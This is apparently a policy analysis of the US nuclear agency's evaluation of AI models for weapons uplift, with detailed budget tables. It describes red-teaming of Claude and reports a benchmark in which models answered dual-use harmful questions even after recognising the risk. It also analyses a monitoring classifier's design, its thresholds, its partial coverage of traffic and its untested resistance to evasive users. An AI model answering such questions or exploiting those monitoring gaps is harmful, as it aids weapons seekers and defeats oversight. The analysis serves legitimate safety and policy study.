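Small trials measure uplift imprecisely. Suppose 8 of 20 people succeed with a model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +48 points, so the model might make no difference or a very large one. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 11 to 29 points.

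Biologists can run trials like this with harmless stand-ins. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of how well GPT-4o, a model that can respond to images and speech, could help people in a working laboratory. Both experts and novices were to take part, and the proposed tasks included growing cells and putting foreign genetic material into an organism. The announcement described the method but gave no results. A nuclear equivalent is much harder to design because a volunteer who succeeded at a realistic design task might create Restricted Data. Testers can instead ask experts to judge how much a model's answers would help a novice, but this doesn't measure the help directly.

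Cleared experts then judge whether an answer is true, whether it goes beyond open sources, and whether it would matter to someone trying to build a weapon. A true answer may be of little help if any competent physicist could solve the same problem in a week. Some false answers could waste years of an adversary's time, so a model that makes many confident mistakes may be less dangerous than its fluency suggests. Experts may disagree about an answer, so a good test would have them score it separately before they compare notes.

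Last, NNSA gives the developer some information about the results. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it received only high-level metrics and guidance. A company may therefore learn that a subject is a problem without learning which answer caused concern, which makes the fault harder to fix. It can make the model refuse a wide range of questions on the subject, but this may also block students and reactor engineers.

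NNSA and Anthropic found a way for NNSA's experts to share some of what they knew without revealing the secrets that made an answer dangerous. According to Anthropic, after a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations with Claude.

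The pilot also showed how slow testing can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the first model two months after the tests began, and NNSA was still red-teaming it in November 2024. Biden's 30-day limit, set during the pilot, would have forced much faster testing, but the 30 days began only when NNSA received the model on a suitable system. If getting the model onto that system took three months, NNSA could have met its deadline and still reported on a model the public had been using for months.

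### What Nuclear Threat Science does

Nuclear Threat Science, which leads NNSA's work on AI threats, already assesses improvised and stolen weapons. Its staff ask whether a design would work, how powerful it would be and how to disable it. They can ask the same questions about a design proposed by a chatbot, so NNSA didn't need a new kind of specialist to test AI.

The subprogramme draws on five national laboratories for its research on materials, computer codes and experiments. It also works with the plants that make weapon parts and exchanges classified information with Britain and France. These links are useful for AI testing because people from the production plants know whether an amateur could make a shape that a designer has judged to be right.

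For FY2027, NNSA wants the subprogramme to study open-source and proprietary language models and advise officials on their effects. It also wants to find out whether AI tools can undermine current rules for protecting information. Those rules allow some facts to be published on the assumption that people would struggle to connect them. That assumption could fail if a model can read thousands of papers and find the connections. The remedy might then be to change what the laboratories publish, which would help even against models whose developers refuse to cooperate.

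NNSA also wants to develop its "comprehensive and scalable framework" for assessing how AI improvements and digital security threats add to adversaries' nuclear abilities. It does not explain how the framework will work. NNSA needs one because fully evaluating every important model could take many experts. Suppose 30 such models appear in a year and each evaluation takes ten experts one month. Testing them all would take 300 months of expert time, or 25 people working full time for the year. If automated tests could show that 24 of the models were no more capable than ones NNSA had already examined, five people could evaluate the remaining six.

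Such a filter has to be good at finding dangerous models, because experts may never examine the ones it clears. It would also need regular replacement, because the test can't be used to rank the strongest models once most models answer every question correctly, and models may learn the answers if the questions leak. NNSA has an advantage in preventing leaks, because classified questions should never appear in a company's training data.

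Question sets also can't measure what an agent could do with publicly available physics codes, which NNSA wants to assess. To do that, its experts have to watch the agent work through a long task, which takes more computing and more of their time than marking answers.

The FY2027 request is some evidence that NNSA kept to Biden's plan under Trump. In it, NNSA says its experts should evaluate the "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of frontier models, the words Biden used to define the task in 2024. But the request came before Trump rescinded the memorandum, as Congress was already holding hearings on it in April 2026. The request is therefore stronger evidence of what NNSA intended while the duty still existed than of what it will do now.

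### What is public about the results

Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the 2024 pilot, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, the company said it relied on NNSA for nuclear and radiological evaluations instead of running its own. It also said it did not publish the results, so the card does not show how large the experts thought the risk was.

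OpenAI has published more about its method. It tested its o1 model, released in 2024, with multiple-choice questions based on unclassified information, and acknowledged that a thorough assessment would need the US government's help. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework and moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories it formally tracks to a list for further research. That is sensible, since the company can't measure this risk well by itself, but it also means that a new model can go through OpenAI's main safety process without having to meet a nuclear threshold.

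Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 was more specific. It found that the company's models were getting better at producing detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but that none consistently got a user through the hardest stages. This is the most informative of the three public positions, although Google was assessing its own product. All three companies have since released stronger models, so these findings cannot establish what the best models of late 2026 could do.

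Anthropic released its models after NNSA had tested earlier ones, but the release does not show what the tests found. NNSA may have found nothing serious, found problems that the company thought it could control with refusals and monitoring, or finished too late to affect the release. The classifier is equally unclear evidence of what the models could do. NNSA thought some conversations were worth catching, but a person can show alarming intentions without getting any useful help.

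An open, government-backed chemistry test gives a rough idea of what such tests can show. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and tried it on about 30 frontier models. Scale built the benchmark with CAISI, which chose the subject. On average the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

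More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. An unclassified nuclear benchmark could test for the same fault, and its designers could publish the scores. It could not measure how close a model's answers came to the secret ones, so it could only supplement the classified tests.

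### If material is the main barrier, does knowledge matter?

Many nuclear specialists doubt that chatbots change much, because the hardest part of making a bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium, and a group without it can't build a weapon even with perfect instructions. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington State that produced these materials. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

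An experiment at what is now Lawrence Livermore supports the sceptics. In 1964 the laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public information. Within three years they had a design that weapons experts reportedly judged workable. This suggests that design is not the main obstacle to building a weapon for a few capable people, so a chatbot that helps them design one faster would leave the main obstacle in place.

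But those physicists had doctorates and could work for years without fear of arrest. A model might matter more to a group with less talent, or one that has to finish before the police find it. The experiment also covered only design on paper. Building a device takes practical skills that people usually learn from one another, and it is uncertain how well a model can teach them in writing.

Libya's programme is evidence for both sides. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya centrifuge parts and drawings of a bomb, but Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Sceptics can point out that documents were not enough. People who worry about AI can reply that Libya lacked engineers who could make the equipment work, and that a model which diagnoses faults and answers follow-up questions is closer to an engineer than to a drawing.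 Obtaining nuclear material also depends partly on knowledge, because a state has to learn how to produce it.

NNSA warns that adversaries could use AI to lower the barriers to proliferation and find new routes to a weapon. A state could gain from help with purchasing and concealment as well as physics. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model's developer could not monitor its use.

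A terrorist group would have to both get enough material and make a device that works, so its overall chance of success is the product of the two chances. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the second figure to 20 per cent, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 500. Better security that halved the chance of getting the material would cancel that increase. These numbers are invented, but they show how the sceptics could be right that material is the bigger obstacle and still be wrong to conclude that knowledge adds nothing.

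Radiological weapons require far less technical knowledge than nuclear weapons, so preventing a model from discussing them would give limited protection while radioactive sources remain easy to steal. Removing caesium machines from blood banks prevents their theft regardless of which chatbot a thief uses, so diverting money from that work to model tests would probably increase the radiological risk.

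## How does the nuclear-conversation classifier built with Anthropic work, and how reliable is it?

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from ones that might concern weapons development. In a small test it caught about 95 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test was too small to show how many innocent Claude users the classifier would flag, and Anthropic has not published error rates from real use.

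### How the two sides built it

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built the classifier from a list of warning signs that NNSA drew up after red-teaming Claude. The classifier assesses conversations as they happen, and Anthropic compares it to a spam filter. Such filters usually score each item and flag those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more questions about weapons but also flags more harmless ones from students and reactor engineers. Anthropic has not published its threshold or NNSA's list.

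Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Real conversations labeled by weapons experts would have made the most realistic test, but Anthropic would have had to show its users' private conversations to the government, and the experts' labels might have revealed secrets. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 test prompts, a number reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some prompts were concerning and some were harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

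This arrangement protected both sides' secrets but made the test less independent, because NNSA supplied the warning signs and the examples and then checked the results. The test therefore measures how well the classifier reproduces NNSA's judgement. If NNSA's list of warning signs leaves out a worrying kind of question, the classifier will probably miss it and the test won't reveal the gap. Anthropic also did not say whether the final score came from new prompts. Classifiers usually do better on examples that their developers have already used to improve them.

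### What the test results mean

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Every mistake was a concerning prompt that it labelled harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported these mistakes as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected the story. The correction matters because missed prompts may let a dangerous user continue, rather than putting an innocent user under suspicion.

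Anthropic did not say how many of the 300 prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply about 80. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 per cent of the whole set, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2), or roughly 220, were concerning. Rounding in the published figures could change the estimate of harmless prompts by about five either way.

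Because of the mix of prompts, a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73 per cent, so the 96 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. The detection rate is more informative. It was measured on 220 prompts, and allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for prompts of this kind probably lies between 91 and 97 per cent.

The test provides much weaker evidence about false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *r* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3.7 per cent. A result of zero out of 80 is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7 per cent.

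### Why a low error rate can still produce thousands of false alarms

If people had a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of them were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. With a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, it would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flagged conversation in 390 would be concerning. The totals of a million and 100 are invented because Anthropic has not published the real ones, though it says nuclear conversations are rare.

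The actual false-alarm rate may be far lower. The table shows how much difference the rate makes, and how many harmless prompts the classifier would have to process without a false alarm to rule out a higher one.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless test prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% | 80 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 300 |
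| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

The test result is consistent with every row of the table. Anthropic wrote that the absence of false alarms suggested the system would not flag legitimate teaching, medicine or research, but 80 prompts are too few to support that claim. Showing that even half of the alarms were real would take about 30,000 harmless prompts. Overall accuracy would not help in judging the classifier on real traffic either, because in this example a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

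A second check can make the number of alarms manageable. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 95 per cent of the real ones, about 370 false alarms and 90 real ones would remain in the worst case in the table, so roughly one in five would be real. At ten minutes per conversation, a person would need about 77 hours to read these. Reading all 37,000 would take more than 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

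As with the tools for finding hidden weapons plants, the second check helps this much only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Human reviewers at Anthropic can often recognise a history essay, but without a clearance they can't tell whether one of Claude's answers comes close to classified information. Anthropic has not explained when, if ever, it would ask NNSA about a real conversation.

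### What happened on real conversations

The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use, though it had produced none in the test. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then reviewed the flagged conversations using what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a system examines several conversations together. With that added context, the system correctly identified them as discussions of the news.

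This is good evidence that the second check can correct one kind of mistake. But a burst of similar conversations during a news event is probably easier to explain than one odd conversation on a quiet day, and Anthropic did not say how many alarms the second check dismissed or whether any of those were real.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught concerning content. In its example, the classifier flagged deliberately alarming prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers were using in a routine test. They did not know the classifier was running, so they could not adjust their prompts to suit it, which made the test fairer. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts the classifier caught or missed, and it did not describe catching any real users with bad intentions. There may have been none, or the company may have had reasons not to disclose them.

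In August 2025 the classifier was an "experimental addition" that monitored only part of Claude's traffic. If it checked a tenth of all conversations, for example, it would catch about 9 of every 100 concerning ones, even with a good test score. Anthropic described the classifier as a monitoring tool and did not say that it stopped Claude from answering.

Anthropic has described stronger protection against biological and chemical weapons. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), it tests the classifiers for those risks with red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. It has not published comparable tests of the nuclear classifier. The evidence shows that the nuclear classifier recognises fairly clear cases, but not how well it would detect people trying to avoid notice.

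### Is the danger real, and who gets the data?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, argued in WIRED in 2025 that the project assumed the danger it was meant to prevent and gave a private company access to sensitive data. She has since applied the first objection to AI catastrophes in general, telling Bloomberg in September 2026 that with scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them" (quoted by the AI Now Institute).

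Anthropic defends the classifier as preparation, arguing in its announcement that it had to monitor whether increasingly capable models could give users dangerous technical knowledge. Building a safeguard before anyone needs it makes sense, particularly when the first failure could be very serious. But the same reasoning could justify almost any safeguard, however small the risk, and this one takes up scarce experts' time and exposes innocent users' conversations to review.

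Khlaaf is right that the public evidence does not establish the danger, since the results of NNSA's tests are secret. Anthropic could help by publishing how many alarms it reviewed and how many were justified. But even many justified alarms would show only that people were asking worrying questions. NNSA would have to say whether the model's answers went beyond what is already public, and that information might be classified.

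Her second objection is weaker for the classifier than for other projects. NNSA prepared the list for people without clearances and, because the prompts were artificial, did not have to share its classified findings. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic said that it still poorly understood who might misuse its models to make weapons and which abilities would matter, because its access to information was limited. The list could still help an adversary because it shows what NNSA's experts consider suspicious, so Anthropic has to protect it.

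The concern about data is more serious when a company's models work directly with nuclear records. In a report on AI in nuclear licensing, Guerra and Khlaaf warn that giving models sensitive nuclear data creates a new proliferation risk, partly because commercial language models and their supply chains are poorly secured. The Genesis Mission could raise similar problems. The laboratories hold decades of archived data that could be prepared for training AI, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When Anthropic joined Genesis, it said that Claude could draw on 50 years of the Energy Department's research and proposed connecting Claude to scientific instruments. Much of that research is unclassified and harmless, but the access is far broader than the classifier needed.

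### Have other companies adopted it?

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Amazon and Meta later joined. It hoped other developers would build similar classifiers with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could do so easily. No other developer appears to have announced using the method. A company could have adopted it without saying so, since firms have good reasons not to describe their monitoring in detail.

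A developer that copied the program would also need NNSA's list, tests suited to its own users, and people to review the conversations it flags, all of which may be harder to get than the program itself. Companies may see little reason to do this while the evidence of danger is secret and nobody requires them to. The approach is also of little use for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor them.

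### Did the federal dispute interrupt the work?

Anthropic fell out with the Trump administration in February 2026 over how the military could use Claude. The company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually reserves this penalty for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

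The order also covered NNSA. In March an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome, so it is unclear whether their joint work stopped.

Trump's wording is also ambiguous. Scientists at Livermore, where Anthropic had introduced Claude before the dispute, were plainly using its technology. An NNSA expert who questions Claude to test whether it is dangerous also has to run the model, but for a very different purpose. An official could reasonably have read the order as ending both activities or only the first.

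The laboratories' contractors had another reason for caution, because Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Honeywell and Bechtel, which help run Sandia and Livermore, both have military contracts. Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

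Two courts later reached different conclusions about the designation. On 28 August a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon kept its ban, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration divided over the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but does not decide whether NNSA may test the model.

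The Commerce Department also restricted two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. That dispute concerned cybersecurity and is not evidence about the nuclear work. The administration lifted the restrictions within three weeks, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

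The system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, while the weapons evaluations in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, concern chemical and biological weapons. This change can't show that Trump's order stopped NNSA's tests, because Anthropic also changed its safety policy (Anthropic, 2023) between the two cards, on 24 February, three days before the order. None of the new policy's four categories of catastrophic risk is nuclear.

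The classifier could have kept running either way, because Anthropic operates it and already has the list. By the time the company joined Genesis, it was describing the joint development as a past project, so there may have been little left to interrupt. A lasting break would do more harm to the testing of new models, because Anthropic has relied on NNSA to evaluate nuclear risk. Without NNSA's experts, the company would have no good way to learn whether a stronger Claude required new warning signs.

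## Has AI taken money from nonproliferation?

The budget figures show little evidence that AI has taken money from nonproliferation. Most of the cuts NNSA proposes for FY2027 come from moving plutonium work to warhead production and from asking other countries to pay more for their own nuclear security. The largest increases in the nonproliferation account go to counterterrorism and emergency response. AI gets part of that money. NNSA doesn't say how much, but the amount can't be more than a fraction of the cuts.

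### A flat account beside a growing one

The nonproliferation account received $2,396 million in FY2025 and $2,367 million in FY2026. NNSA has asked for $2,390 million for FY2027, 1 per cent more than the account received in FY2026. But in FY2026 its programmes also had $49 million left over from earlier years, which gave them $2,416 million to spend. The request is 1 per cent below that total, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*. It also includes $14 million for the pensions of former University of California employees at Livermore and Los Alamos, up from $500,000. Without pensions, the money for programme work would fall by $40 million, or 1.7 per cent.

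Inflation makes the fall larger. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, NNSA would need $2,542 million in FY2027 to buy what $2,396 million bought in FY2025, and the request is 6 per cent short of that. With inflation at 2 per cent, the gap would be 4 per cent. NNSA plans to raise the account by 2 per cent a year after FY2027, to $2,587 million in FY2031, which would keep the gap from growing only if inflation were 2 per cent or lower.

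NNSA is requesting $27.4 billion for the weapons account in FY2027, 35 per cent more than the FY2026 act provided. That comparison overstates the growth, because the 2025 reconciliation law gave the account another $3.9 billion, most of which NNSA expected to commit in FY2026. If all of it is counted as FY2026 money, the increase is 13 per cent. Nonproliferation got nothing from that law, and its share of NNSA's annual budget would fall from 9.9 per cent in FY2025 to 7.3 per cent in FY2027.

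Even if the weapons account has taken money from nonproliferation, AI had little to do with it. About half of the account's $7.1 billion increase, $3.5 billion, would go to modernising the plants and equipment that make warhead materials and parts. The two main AI items in the account, the new AI budget line and the secure computers at Pacific Northwest, come to $100 million at most, or 1.4 per cent of the increase. Cancelling both would not cover the $135 million cut to Global Material Security, the programme that secures nuclear and radioactive material and works against smuggling. Reversing that cut would take about 2 per cent of the weapons increase.

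### The request line by line

The table gives the figures from the Department of Energy's request for the account, in millions of dollars and without adjustment for inflation.

| Budget line | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 | NNSA's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Material Security, total | 492.0 | 525.3 | 390.6 | −26% | |
| International nuclear security | 64.7 | 86.0 | 61.0 | −29% | Extra FY2026 money |
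| Radiological security | 246.0 | 258.0 | 193.1 | −25% | Extra FY2026 money |
| Smuggling detection | 181.3 | 181.3 | 136.5 | −25% | Extra FY2026 money |
| Material Management and Minimization, total | 328.1 | 328.0 | 265.8 | −19% | |
| Reactor conversion and uranium supply | 143.2 | 143.2 | 117.8 | −18% | Extra FY2026 money, partly offset by new fuel work |
| Removal of nuclear material | 37.8 | 37.7 | 68.9 | +83% | Equipment to remove spent fuel quickly; work in Norway and elsewhere |
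| Plutonium management | 147.0 | 147.0 | 79.0 | −46% | Transfer to warhead production; less disposal |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 | +1% | No significant change |
| Research and development, total | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 | +1% | |
| Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 | −1% | No major change |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 | +3% | Faster work on small, concealed tests |
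| Forensics research | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 | −21% | Priority for other research |
| Maintaining rare skills | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 | +8% | Oak Ridge supercomputer |
| Construction | 40.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −100% | Plutonium disposal project cancelled |
| Emergency Management | 23.8 | 33.1 | 35.0 | +6% | Protection from electromagnetic threats |
| Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, total | 507.1 | 498.3 | 650.6 | +31% | |
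| Nuclear Emergency Support Team | 281.7 | 268.0 | 321.4 | +20% | Equipment and delayed training |
| Forensics operations | 62.9 | 62.9 | 83.3 | +32% | Faster tracing of material |
| Nuclear Threat Science | 148.0 | 148.0 | 200.1 | +35% | Assessments of weapons, reactors and AI |
| Preparedness and collaboration | 14.5 | 14.5 | 19.3 | +34% | State and local training |
| Buildings and equipment | 0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | +430% | Operations centre in Albuquerque |
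| Pensions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.1 | +2,726% | Payments for former laboratory staff |
| Money left from earlier years | 0 | −49.0 | 0 | | |
| Total | 2,396.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 | +1% | |

The main change is a shift in funding from prevention to response. The programmes that keep material and know-how from spreading, or detect it when they do, would lose $194 million, while those for counterterrorism and emergencies would gain $154 million. Prevention would drop from 78 to 71 per cent of the account. NNSA has made a good argument against this shift in its own defence of Global Material Security, where it says that stopping threats abroad greatly reduces what the country has to spend on them at home.

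The forensics research budget would fall, but the operational forensics budget would rise by $20 million, and total forensics funding would rise by 13 per cent. Laboratories would spend more on turning existing methods into field equipment and less on finding new methods. That could hurt them later, but NNSA isn't withdrawing from forensics.

Congress has not yet enacted a budget that moves money from nonproliferation to AI. Nuclear Threat Science, which leads NNSA's work on AI threats, received the same amount in FY2025 and FY2026, while Global Material Security grew by 7 per cent. The emergency team's budget fell by $14 million, about 5 per cent, in FY2026, which may be why it put off training that year. Nuclear Threat Science can't have received that money, because its budget didn't grow.

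The closest thing to an enacted shift toward AI is in Nonproliferation and Arms Control, which lost $15 million in FY2026. Its budget for monitoring and verification, which now includes work on what remains of Iran's nuclear programme, fell from $118 million to $103 million. Its budget for supply-chain security, which includes protecting American AI technology and export controls on chips, rose from $42 million to $49 million. NNSA doesn't say how much of that $7 million was for AI or chips, and the same budget pays for thousands of ordinary export licence reviews. NNSA also changed the programme's reporting categories, so the FY2025 figures may not be strictly comparable. Even if the whole increase was for AI and chips, it equals less than half of what monitoring and verification lost, and controls on chips are themselves nonproliferation work.

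### Will leftover money cover the cut to material security?

NNSA defends the whole cut to Global Material Security, including the part that falls on radioactive sources, on the grounds that Congress gave more than the administration requested in FY2026 and the surplus will pay for FY2027 projects. It says the lower request is enough for all its planned priority work.

The site table partly supports this. Washington headquarters held $176 million of the programme's FY2026 money, compared with $5 million a year earlier. That is more than the $135 million cut, so NNSA may well have enough to keep most projects going through FY2027. But funding for FY2026 and FY2027 totals $916 million, an average of $458 million a year, which is 7 per cent below FY2025 even before inflation.

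The explanation works less well for the years after that, because money left over from a single year can't fill a five-year gap. NNSA plans to request $398 million for the programme in FY2028 and $423 million in FY2031, which would still be 14 per cent below FY2025.

The FY2026 money may also not have been extra. The smuggling programme received $181.3 million in both FY2025 and FY2026, so it had a surplus only compared with what the administration had wanted to give it. The budget for international nuclear security barely changed if we include the $20 million of older money that, according to a footnote in the request, it could also spend in FY2025. Without that money, the budget appears to have grown by a third in FY2026. If NNSA's explanation accounts for the whole cut, the administration must have wanted about $390 million for Global Material Security in FY2026 as well. It has therefore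 probably sought the lower level two years running, and Congress refused it the first time.

NNSA's stated policy reasons for a smaller programme concern other countries. It wants foreign partners to pay more of the costs and to take over running and maintaining their radiation detectors sooner. It will concentrate its anti-smuggling work on a limited number of priority countries. It also prefers detectors for use between official crossings and inside a country, where intelligence suggests most seizures happen. These detectors typically cost a fifth as much to deploy as the fixed monitors NNSA used to install.

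The counter-smuggling programme is adding machine learning to its detection work in the hope of cutting costs, but NNSA doesn't give this as a reason for the programme's smaller budget. It also hasn't said that any of the programme's money will go to AI.

### Plutonium for warheads and reactors

Plutonium management would account for the whole cut to Material Management and Minimization. It would lose $68 million, while the rest of the programme would gain about $6 million, for a net loss of $62 million.

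About $57 million of the plutonium cut comes from moving the recovery facility at Los Alamos to the weapons programme, which will use it to help make pits. Most of the rest follows from President Trump's order of May 2025. The order halted NNSA's plan to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, except where the department has legal obligations to South Carolina, which stores much of the material. The department has since identified 19.7 tonnes of plutonium that companies could use as reactor fuel, and NNSA wants to reclassify some of the rest as needed for defence. It has also cancelled a half-built disposal project at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and is sending the equipment to a planned pit factory there.

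People who see disposal as nonproliferation can fairly call this a loss, because the United States is reusing material it had promised to get rid of. Supporters can answer that the plutonium is already under American guard and that burning it in a reactor also uses it up. That answer is reasonable for fuel, provided the companies handling it are as well guarded as the government's own sites, but it doesn't apply to pits. Either way, the plutonium and the money go to the nuclear industry and the weapons programme, not to AI.

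### The most that AI could have taken

Nuclear Threat Science would gain $52 million in FY2027, while Global Material Security and Material Management and Minimization would together lose $197 million. Even if NNSA spent the whole increase on AI, that spending would equal only 26 per cent of the combined cuts.

NNSA plans to spend the increase for Nuclear Threat Science on much besides AI, including studies of foreign weapons for the military and intelligence agencies. In explaining the larger $152 million increase for counterterrorism, NNSA lists eight kinds of spending. AI appears in one, after a sentence about speeding up reviews of civil nuclear technology. If a tenth of the Nuclear Threat Science increase went to AI, that would be about $5 million, less than 3 per cent of the two cuts. That money would still be spent on nonproliferation, since its purpose is to find out whether AI makes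 weapons easier to get.

AI could be taking more from detection research. The Proliferation Detection programme plans to train AI models while its budget is 3 per cent smaller than in FY2025, or about 9 per cent smaller after inflation of 3 per cent a year. If the AI work grows, other work in that budget has to shrink. That would be a choice between two ways of finding secret weapons programmes, and AI may be the better use of the money. But Congress would have trouble noticing the choice, because NNSA publishes no breakdown and the request describes the budget change only as "no major change".

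### Which laboratories would gain and lose

The site tables show how much each laboratory would receive from the nonproliferation account. Because headquarters still held much of the FY2026 money, the last column compares the request with FY2025. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Site | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 | Change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 409.3 | 377.4 | 345.4 | −8% | −16% |
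| Sandia | 327.7 | 296.5 | 336.1 | +13% | +3% |
| Livermore | 259.0 | 250.8 | 283.0 | +13% | +9% |
| Pacific Northwest | 269.6 | 195.3 | 238.8 | +22% | −11% |
| Oak Ridge | 194.7 | 191.2 | 211.4 | +11% | +9% |
| Idaho | 106.1 | 61.0 | 72.4 | +19% | −32% |
| Argonne | 60.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 | +4% | −22% |
| Kansas City plant | 47.2 | 54.2 | 81.4 | +50% | +73% |
| Washington headquarters | 209.6 | 481.2 | 250.8 | −48% | +20% |

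The FY2026 column can be misleading, as Pacific Northwest's figures show. The request would give the laboratory $31 million less than in FY2025, though it looks like a 22 per cent gain over FY2026. The laboratory's anti-smuggling money falls from $62 million to $18 million in the FY2026 column, then rises to $51 million in the request. Headquarters was probably still holding the laboratory's share, since NNSA almost certainly hadn't cut the work by 70 per cent and then restored it.

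Los Alamos loses more nonproliferation money than any other laboratory, whether compared with FY2025 or FY2026, and nearly all of the loss comes from plutonium work. Excluding that work, its nonproliferation funding would rise by $26 million, or 8 per cent, from FY2026, mainly because of counterterrorism, but would fall by 1 per cent from FY2025. Livermore, Sandia and the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, also gain from counterterrorism.

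Of the laboratories, Pacific Northwest comes closest to trading nonproliferation for AI. It would lose $31 million of nonproliferation money compared with FY2025, mostly for securing radioactive sources, stopping smuggling and converting reactors. NNSA wants to spend $70 million of weapons money there on secure AI computing, so the laboratory's total funding could still rise. But the two sums come from different accounts, and NNSA attributes the nonproliferation cuts to leftover funds and to shifting costs to partners. The new money would also do little for the people who lose work, because someone who installs radiation detectors abroad can't easily move to running an AI computer.

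There is a similar coincidence at Idaho. Its nonproliferation money would be $34 million below FY2025, with nearly all of the drop in reactor conversion, and it now leads the $60 million Genesis project on nuclear plants. The Genesis money covers three years and comes from a different part of the department. Idaho's loss may also be smaller than it looks, because the FY2027 figures still assign $39 million for reactor conversion to headquarters, which could send part of it to Idaho.

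### What Congress has done

For FY2026, Congress gave nonproliferation more than the administration wanted, at least in the four programmes where NNSA now attributes its cuts to the extra money. The final act gave the account $2.37 billion, while NNSA's total budget rose by $1.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 Energy Water Minibus Summary*. Nonproliferation funding therefore stayed roughly level while weapons funding grew.

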